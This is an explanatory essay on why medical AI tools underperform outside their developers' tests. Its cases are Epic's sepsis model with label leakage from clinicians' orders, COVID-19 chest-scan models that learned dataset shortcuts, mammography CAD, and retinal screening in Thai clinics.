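A hypothetical patient arrives at noon with pneumonia. At 1 p.m. a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. Epic's software raises an alert at 2 p.m., and at 4 p.m. the patient's kidneys begin to fail. She goes home after eight days, and a clerk later puts a sepsis code on her bill. Whether the alert was early depends on whether it is compared with the doctor's suspicion, the kidney failure or the billing code.

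Judged by the billing code, the alert was correct, but the code doesn't record a time, so it can't show whether the alert was early. The alert came two hours before the patient met clinical criteria that require a failing organ, but an hour too late for the doctor.

Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases. Because the codes don't record when sepsis began, the company dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the first independent test, at the University of Michigan, objected to both choices, according to Michigan Medicine's account of the work. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes don't reliably show who had sepsis. A model trained on cases that clinicians recognized, timed from when they recognized them, has no examples of the cases they missed.

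Clinical criteria do not depend on billing codes, but there are several sets of them. Sepsis-3, the set researchers use most, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. SEP-1, which the US government uses to grade hospitals, requires at least two general signs, such as fever or a fast heartbeat, plus a failing organ. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for counting cases, requires a culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and a failing organ.

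The choice of definition affects both the number of sepsis cases and the model's measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applied all three definitions to the same 198,494 visits to a Boston-area hospital group in 2024. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the Adult Sepsis Event and 2,366 under SEP-1. The same scores from the second version of Epic's model had an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event and 0.94 for SEP-1.

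An alarm should catch sepsis that staff have not noticed, but none of these criteria identifies those cases. Sepsis-3 studies count an infection as suspected if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody ever suspected therefore counts as not having had it, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm.

### The test at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used Epic's model with a threshold of 6. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the CDC's criteria, or if it had a sepsis billing code together with two general signs and a failing organ within six hours, so a billing code alone was not enough.

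Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The abstract gives enough counts to rebuild the table of alerts by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. It flagged 18% of all stays, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with about 7% of stays overall. An alert therefore less than doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis.

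These figures count each stay once, however many times the score crossed the threshold. A doctor who evaluated each patient only at the first alert would examine eight people to find one with sepsis. A doctor who re-evaluated patients each time the score was above the threshold, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

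Clinicians had already noticed many of the 843 patients. Wong and colleagues checked which of them had received antibiotics in time, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it, and found that all but 183 had. So about one in 38 of the software's 6,971 alerts identified a septic patient whose treatment was late.

The 183 are 7% of all 2,552 septic stays. News reports often described this result as the model finding 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, and the paper's own wording is easy to read that way. The share of missed patients that the model found would be higher than 7%, because clinicians missed only some of the septic patients.

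### Epic's reply

Epic used the same number in its defense. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that in real-time use the model "would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". Epic said the model was meant to find patients who are harder to recognize. That is a fair point, because an alarm that repeats what the staff already believe does little harm if it also catches people they would have overlooked. But 183 is an upper limit on how many overlooked patients the alerts could have caught. Staff may have suspected sepsis in some of these patients even though antibiotics were late, and they would still have had to pick the patients out of nearly 7,000 alerts.

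Epic also said that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUC, because the first version used the same weights in every hospital and a different cutoff could not change how the model ranked patients.

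There was disagreement about whether the 183 patients showed the model was useful, but Singh was more conciliatory about the AUC. He told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said.

Some evidence supports his view that both figures could be right. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites, scored the first version against diagnosis codes at other hospitals and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. However, Epic's test and Michigan's differed in the hospital, the definition and the hours that counted, so the 2021 study could not show how much each difference contributed to the drop.

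### An antibiotic order as a prediction

The hours turned out to matter most, as the invented test on 1,000 patients can show. It flagged 80 of the 100 who had the disease and 90 of the 900 who didn't. Suppose the disease is sepsis and the test is a one-line program that flags every patient whose doctor has ordered antibiotics. Its AUC is 0.85, higher than any Epic reported, even though every alert goes to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics.

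If we count only the hours before the antibiotic order, the program flags nobody, so all patients get the same score and the AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance. Researchers call this **label leakage**, in which information from the diagnosis gets into the data the model uses to predict it.

Epic's first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at Michigan, suspected that other parts of the record also reflected doctors' judgments, though less obviously. Some of the data, she says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". For example, doctors usually order a blood culture because they suspect an infection.

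Wiens's group measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which covered 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient first met the criteria for sepsis. This is partly because the government's SEP-1 rules reward hospitals for treating early.

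They then scored the model three times, each time cutting off the later hours at an earlier point:

| Scores that counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the doctor's first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows use the same hospital, patients and definition. The middle row nearly reproduces the 0.63 from the 2021 study, which also stopped counting at the onset of sepsis. In the bottom row, the model's flags were right 5% of the time, which is no better than flagging patients at random, since about 5% of all these stays involved sepsis.

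Blood culture orders leaked more information into the score than antibiotic orders did. When the researchers used only scores from before the blood culture order, the AUC was 0.53, the lowest for any single order. Using only scores from before the fluids order barely changed the AUC, which was 0.61. A doctor may order fluids for many reasons but usually orders a blood culture after coming to suspect infection fairly strongly.

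Part of the drop comes from the thinner record early in a stay rather than from leakage. The median septic patient had 22 test and drug orders on file when treatment began and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, without doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15, so perhaps more than half of Epic's drop came from having to predict earlier with less data. This split is rough, because nurses' scores can also reflect suspicion of sepsis.

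The first order is also an imperfect sign that doctors had recognized sepsis. In nearly half of the sepsis cases it was a lactate test, which doctors sometimes order without specifically suspecting sepsis. An alert might therefore still have helped during some of the hours that the strictest analysis excluded.

A second group of researchers reached much the same result by comparing when the score rose with when clinicians acted, EHRIntelligence reported. At thresholds of 8 to 10, where the model's accuracy was more balanced, clinicians had first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. At those settings the model also missed more cases and was slower than older checklists. This weakens the case for Epic's advice to raise the threshold, because a score that climbs as evidence accumulates reaches 10 later than it reaches 6, and by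 then the doctor has usually noticed. Epic had said that its model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did, according to TechTarget.

### The same model in different hospitals

The model might do better outside Michigan's hospital, which takes very sick patients. Researchers at three universities tested this on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that it may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less sick.

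Hospitals would want nearly the reverse, since those with the most sepsis have the most to gain from an alarm. The likely reason is that AUC depends on whom the septic patients are compared with. In an emergency department, the model has to rank a person with sepsis above one with a sprained ankle. In intensive care, it has to rank that person above someone recovering from a heart operation, who may also have a fast heartbeat, abnormal blood tests and a failing kidney. Single measurements showed the same pattern at the hospital with the confirmed sepsis cases, where 95% of the variables in the records had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Some of that gap could reflect how many patients each department had.

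The Boston-area study shows how much the mix of patients can inflate a model's AUC. Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.89 across all visits, but 68% of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, almost none of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the ones staff are most likely to be unsure about, the AUC was 0.75.

The number of alerts can also change when the patients change. Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals jumped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, even though canceled elective surgery had left the hospitals with fewer patients, according to University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Nobody had altered the software. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 is an infection that can cause fever and organ failure, but staff had to deal with them either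 way.

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, searched for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025. TechTarget reports that the pooled AUC for the sepsis model was 0.65. Results varied widely around that average, so a hospital can't use it to predict how well the model will work on its own patients.

### Version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. Epic identified the sepsis cases in the training data with the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals could also retrain the model on their own past patients, which addressed the complaint that every hospital had to use the same weights. The model's inputs still include the medicines staff have given.

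The largest independent test is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by some of the original Michigan researchers and colleagues in Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. All four hospital groups had retrained the model locally. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Hospital group | Stays with sepsis | AUC before onset | AUC before the first order | Flags that were right |
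|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better everywhere. The most important improvement is that version 2's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers moved the cutoff back to the doctor's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture (fourth column). Among the septic patients version 2 caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. On this evidence, version 2 detects sepsis before clinicians act, which version 1 did not do at Michigan.

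Performance still varied between hospitals, and the two groups with the most sepsis again had the lowest AUCs. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The analysis excluded 30% of septic patients at Michigan because they had met the sepsis criteria within their first hour, before they had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period.

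This study also had a circularity, which the paper acknowledges. Because the alerts were live, an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, making the patient more likely to meet Sepsis-3 and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The study found no rise in the sepsis rate after the new model went in, which makes a large effect unlikely.

Two other tests avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. One was the Boston-area study with the three definitions. It reported that limiting the scores to the hours before treatment made no significant difference, unlike in the work by Kamran and colleagues. That result is weaker evidence for Sepsis-3, because the study set the Sepsis-3 start time at the first culture or antibiotic and so had already excluded the hours after those orders. SEP-1 is a better check because its start time depends on the patient's symptoms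 and organ function, and under that definition the AUC fell slightly. Using only scores from before the first lactate test, which isn't part of Sepsis-3, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. But the precision of the alerts also rose, which suggests that this analysis covered a sicker group of patients, in whom sepsis was more common and harder to distinguish.

Most alerts were still false. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the Boston model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of the sepsis, but only 11% of its flags were correct. The first version had about the same percentage at Michigan in 2021, but sepsis was more than twice as common there. With the old model's sensitivity and specificity, about 5 or 6% of flags in Boston would have been correct, so the new model did roughly twice as well on this measure.

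The other silent test raises the harder question of how to score such an alarm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that had not retrained the model on their own patients. When scored in the usual way, with one number per stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one.

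The usual way to measure such a model's accuracy uses each patient's highest score. In this study, that meant the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A false alarm three days before a patient became septic therefore isn't counted. Most patients without sepsis also went home within hours, which left little time for a falsely high score. Both effects make the model look more accurate than it is for a nurse who gets an alert and has to decide whether the patient will become septic in the next eight hours.

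Tuttle and colleagues therefore tested the nurse's question of whether a high score in the last two hours means sepsis in the next eight, at every hour of every stay from two hours after admission. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Other researchers who scored individual predictions got better results. Locally retrained models at the four hospital groups had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours, but staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts per case. Tuttle's method is also a stricter test because it compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so a model can otherwise do well just by giving new arrivals higher scores.

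Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think an early false alarm often started the silence in a patient who later became septic, and the silence then blocked the useful alert.

None of these tests measured whether fewer patients died, which needs a different kind of study. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 of the model and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

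## Learning the data set instead of the disease: COVID-19 imaging models

Epic's first sepsis model did worse at Michigan than in the company's own tests, and its accuracy varied between hospitals. Software for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans had a more extreme version of the same problem. In early 2020, laboratory tests for the virus were scarce in some places, and researchers hoped computers could identify infected patients from chest scans. They wrote hundreds of papers within months, many reporting near-perfect scores.

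### A model that reads the hospital's stamp

Suppose a hospital in Milan supplies 1,000 X-rays, all from patients with COVID-19, and a hospital in Boston supplies 1,000 from people without it. Milan's technicians put a small M in the corner of every image, and Boston's put a B. A program that flags every image with an M would rank every infected patient above all the others, for an AUC of 1, without using any information about anyone's lungs.

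Developers usually hold back some images to check that a model hasn't just memorized its training images. They might train on 800 images from each hospital and test on the other 200. This is **internal validation**, in which the test images come from the same sources as the training images. It doesn't reveal the problem here, because the held-back images from Milan also carry an M, so the AUC is still 1.

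**External validation** tests the finished model on patients from other places or times. At a third hospital, which doesn't stamp an M on its images, the program gives every patient the same score and its AUC drops to 0.5. Its AUC would also be 0.5 in Milan on an ordinary day, when the images of all patients with a cough are stamped with an M, whether or not they are infected.

Researchers call a feature like the M a **shortcut**. It correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

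### From 2,212 papers to none

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest scans. They found 2,212, of which 319 were relevant on a full reading. The reviewers then excluded papers that didn't describe their methods well enough for someone else to repeat them. That left 61, or 62 in the version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021. The reviewers judged that none of these models had potential clinical use.

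The University of Cambridge, whose researchers led the review, announced that none of more than 300 models was suitable for patients. The review supports a slightly narrower claim, that none of the models the reviewers could properly check was usable. They rejected 258 papers, some from leading journals, because they were too poorly documented to check properly, and wrote that this was no verdict on the papers' quality.

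Of the 61 papers, 47 reported only internal validation. Thirteen reported external validation, but one of those used two image collections for training and tested its model on a third that already contained both. The team probably didn't know about the overlap. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, and people merged these collections and republished them under new names. The reviewers call the merged collections "Frankenstein datasets".

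Sixteen papers took their comparison group from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five. A model can separate these children from adults with COVID-19 by the size of their chests.

Other papers took the diagnosis from someone's reading of the same scan the model was given, so an infected patient whose lungs looked clear counted as healthy. As with Watson's concordance, the score then measures only agreement with the person who read the scan. Labels from PCR, the laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, are better, but a study that uses them can't show that a model is more accurate than PCR.

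### Swapping the letters

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the usual kind of model to find out how much of a high score can come from shortcuts. Their COVID-19 cases were 408 X-rays from a public collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The 112,120 comparison X-rays came from a single American hospital, so each answer had a separate source, much as in the Milan and Boston example. They also built a data set that looked fairer, in which both groups came from the Valencia region of Spain.

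Each model had an AUC above 0.99 on held-back images from its own data set. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on the other data set, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Using the Spanish data didn't prevent this drop, because its infected and uninfected patients still came from different collections, made at different times.

The researchers checked whether the Spanish images were simply harder to classify. Scientific papers tend to print striking cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, did no better.

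The researchers then mapped which parts of each image had most influenced the score. These were sometimes the lungs, but often the edge of the image, the diaphragm or the letter that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of that letter differed between the collections.

To test whether the letters in the corners of the images mattered, researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The swap raised the model's estimate of the odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. Only 4 of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised the score by more. Moving another uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the score, but not enough to change the model's prediction.

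The models had probably learned some genuine signs of the disease too. When the researchers trained a separate network to make uninfected X-rays look like COVID-19 ones, it clouded the lungs, as the disease does, and also changed the letters and borders. But they concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

These models likely harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly relied on PCR tests. Several hospitals had installed one model, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research.

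### Beyond scans

Models that used other patient data also tended to score lower outside the data they were developed on. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a BMJ review that was updated as new studies appeared. Its final version, from 2022, covers 731 models or tests of models, 75 of them for diagnosis from images. Once laboratory tests became widely available, the reviewers concentrated on the 606 entries about prognosis, such as who would become seriously ill or die. They rated 545 of these, or 90%, at high risk of bias, which means the reported accuracy is probably too high. The most common reason was too few patients.

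Among the few studies at low risk of bias, AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 where developers reported on their own models and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validation. The two ranges cover different sets of models, so they don't show how much any one model's performance dropped. Five models performed adequately in the sounder studies, including one that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate.

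### Flaws that show without a diagnosis

Many of the defects in the COVID-19 data were there to find without knowing whether a single patient was infected.

Duplicate scans are the easiest problem to detect. A program can reduce each scan to a short code, called a perceptual hash, that is nearly the same for copies of the same image, and then look for matching codes. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, did this for 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public data sets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 scans, or about one in nine. Because hashing misses some copies, they also want everyone who publishes a collection to record where each scan came from.

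This old problem persists. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared programs that classify brain tumors, using a collection whose ready-made test folder overlaps its training data. The researchers knew about the overlap but kept the folder so that others could compare results. They also picked out a cleaner subset, which was small for some sources.

Another check is to blank out the lungs. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model given X-rays with the lungs removed could still identify which collection each came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92. It could also "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68, so something other than the state of the lungs produced that score.

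Researchers can also use "Name That Dataset", a test in which a model guesses the source of an image. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried it on four popular collections of chest X-rays. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found that a model could tell such collections apart almost perfectly. A recognizable source does no damage if sick patients are equally common in every collection, but a model can use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis if they are much more common in one collection than in another.

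A more direct check uses the recorded labels without verifying them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut. The models could separate positive from negative images by sharpness or contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

Spotting some shortcuts takes someone who can read an X-ray. A radiologist, for example, would have recognized a toddler's chest. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the usual example for a collapsed lung, in which a model looks for the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model finds patients whose doctors have already made the diagnosis, much as Epic's sepsis score rose after doctors had ordered antibiotics.

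### How often anyone tests outside

In an older count of 516 studies of AI in medical imaging, 31 (6%) had used external validation, according to Health Imaging's *A majority of AI studies don’t adequately validate methods*. Reviews published in 2025 and 2026 mostly cover one specialty each and include studies from earlier years. Their figures for external validation range from 3% to 76%.

The lowest share of studies with external validation was 2 of 61, or 3%, in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. The share was 21 of 154, or 14%, for heart scans in *Methodological quality of cardiac CT and MRI radiomics studies*, and 11 of 40, or 28%, for broken bones in *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*. External validation hasn't become much more common with newer technology. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image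 Analysis* (2026) looked at 705 studies that adapted large general-purpose models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in 173, or 25%.

The highest figure, 75.8%, comes from the brain imaging studies in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, but many of those studies used outside data from institutions in similar places or data that had gone through similar processing. External tests can be even less independent than that. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* counts 40 of 213 studies (19%) with external tests, most of which used another public benchmark. Some, for instance, trained on the 2020 edition of a collection called BraTS and tested on the 2021 edition. Kirchhoff and colleagues cite BraTS as a collection that people have reused and updated for a decade, so some of these tests may include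 patients from the training data.

When researchers test other imaging models on outside data, performance usually falls much less than it did for the COVID-19 models. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six recent studies of CT or MRI models that met their criteria, which included reporting both internal and external validation. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03. Six studies is a very small sample, and teams that test on outside data may also build better models. In an earlier review they cite, 81% of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10. For fetal ultrasound, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reports external validation in 27 of 78 studies and a median fall in accuracy of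 6.4 percentage points.

A small change in average performance can also hide a large increase in false alarms for staff. One of the six models, which looked for broken bones in the neck, still caught about 85% of fractures in a new group of older patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. It now raised a false alarm for 30 of every 100 patients without a fracture, instead of 6.

### Wrong in the same way everywhere

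A model can pass an external test while relying on a shortcut if the same shortcut exists in the training and test data. Technicians usually X-ray patients from behind, but from the front if they are too ill to stand. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could recognize the direction of the X-ray equally well in images from new hospitals. A model that had learned only to spot the front view would find many of the sickest patients almost anywhere, but this wouldn't help doctors, who already know which patients can't stand.

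Errors in the labels can carry over from one data set to another in the same way. The same program labeled two of the largest collections of chest X-rays, one from Stanford and one from a Boston hospital, by searching the radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. Rafferty and Rajan show one Boston report on a cancer patient with a fever. The radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", and the program recorded pneumonia.

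Suppose the program makes this mistake mostly with cancer patients who have a port, a small device under the skin for giving drugs, because their doctors often ask about pneumonia and the radiologist often finds none. At one hospital it labels 150 patients as having pneumonia, of whom 100 have it and 50 have a port but no pneumonia. A model trained on those labels learns to flag both groups. At a second hospital with the same labeling program and the same mix of patients, the model matches every label and has an AUC of 1. A third of its alerts are still wrong, and testing it at ten more such hospitals wouldn't reveal that.

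Someone has to check the labels against better evidence. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review a sample from both collections, and the radiologists often disagreed with the recorded diagnosis. Such a review catches a program's misreadings, but not a pneumonia that doesn't show on the X-ray. PCR sometimes misses infected patients too, though this is a smaller problem. A model that misses the same patients will look correct in every hospital that uses PCR as its reference standard.

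## From accurate output to patient benefit

Good labels and tests in other hospitals can show that a model's output is accurate. Patients benefit only if that output changes their treatment and the new treatment is better.

### Five links

For a correct output to benefit a patient, five things have to happen. The output has to contain something the clinician doesn't already know. The clinician has to see it in time, believe it, and act differently because of it. Finally, that action has to help the patient more than what would have happened otherwise.

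In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 150 die. It then installs an alarm that flags 80% of patients with sepsis.

| Link | Share that passes | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm flags the patient | 80% of 1,000 | 800 |
| Staff had not already noticed | 60% | 480 |
| A clinician sees the alert in time | 75% | 360 |
| The clinician believes it | 75% | 270 |
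| Treatment starts earlier as a result | two-thirds | 180 |
| Earlier treatment saves the patient's life | 5% | 9 |

The alarm correctly flags 800 patients and prevents nine deaths, reducing the total from 150 to 141, or by 6%. It saves few of the 180 patients treated earlier because most would have survived with later treatment, and some would have died either way.

A better model that flagged 90% of the patients would save about one more life. If the hospital instead changed how alerts reach its staff, so that clinicians saw 90% of them in time and believed 90% of those, it would save about four more. This calculation treats the links in the chain as independent, which probably overstates the alarm's benefit, because the patients whom software flags most easily are often the ones staff have already noticed. The model's accuracy also affects later links, because staff stop taking alerts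 seriously after a run of false alarms.

Wrong outputs pass through the same steps. If a nurse sees and believes a false alarm, a healthy patient may get unnecessary antibiotics or an unnecessary biopsy, and that harm has to be subtracted from the total benefit.

A 6% drop in deaths is also hard to measure. A randomized trial would need about 24,000 septic patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15.0% to 14.1%. Most researchers stop well before measuring deaths. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alarms looked beyond accuracy to what happened in real care.

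### Computer marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that the radiologist takes a second look. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the government insurance for older Americans, raised its payments for using it. Radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they used it on 74% of those in the Medicare population.

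The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice, published in 2007, covered 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced the software during those years, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after.

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
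| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

After computer-aided detection (CAD) software arrived, radiologists called back more healthy women and ordered about a fifth more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers. Sensitivity rose, but this could be due to chance, because only 156 women at these facilities had cancer in that period. CAD led to an estimated 157 extra callbacks and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

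A larger study, published in 2015, covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. With CAD they found slightly more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, but no more invasive cancers. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, to allow time to get used to it, made no difference.

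In that study, 107 radiologists worked both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%). The researchers advised caution about this subgroup result, but it fits an earlier laboratory finding that radiologists are more likely to pass over a visible cancer if the software hasn't marked it.

Neither study was randomized, and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder images, although the researchers adjusted for age, time since the last mammogram and other differences. By then the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on the software. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (Fenton, 2015) urged Medicare to stop paying for it.

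CAD mostly failed at the first and third links. Radiologists had already seen most of the cancers it marked. On the most optimistic view, for every 1,000 women, the software could reveal one cancer that the radiologist would have missed, but it would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist had to dismiss those false marks without also dismissing the one on the missed cancer.

Early tests gave reason to expect many false alarms for each extra cancer found. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without the software. Thirty-one came from women whose cancer had appeared after a screening that found nothing. With CAD the radiologists identified 42.1% of these cancers, up from 32.2%, and called back 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. This trade-off looks fair when a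 quarter of the women have cancer, but much worse in real screening, where about five in 1,000 do. For every 1,000 women screened, the same changes would mean 0.5 more cancers found and 70 more healthy women called back, or 140 callbacks for each extra cancer. That is close to the 157 estimated from practice, though partly by luck, because the test used only cancers that a radiologist had already missed or could not have seen.

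The software did better as a substitute for a person. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared two readers with one reader using CAD in a trial of 31,057 women in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. The pair detected 87.7% of the cancers and the single reader with CAD detected 87.2%. The single reader called back slightly more women. A trial is better evidence than records from practice, but it shows how readers use the software under supervision. American radiologists used it in their own way, and were paid for using it whether or not they considered its marks.

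### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Google built software that grades photographs of the retina for this damage. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand to find out how the software worked in practice (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

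The nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Rejecting doubtful images improves a model's measured accuracy because it makes fewer mistakes on the rest. But patients whose photographs were rejected had to go to a specialist elsewhere, sometimes when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. The clinics also had to upload each image for grading, and slow connections kept patients waiting.

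Suppose the software grades only 80% of photographs and catches 90% of the disease in those. It then catches 72% of the disease overall, and patients whose photographs it does not grade depend on a trip that some will not make. A test on a prepared set of clear photographs would give the 90% figure.

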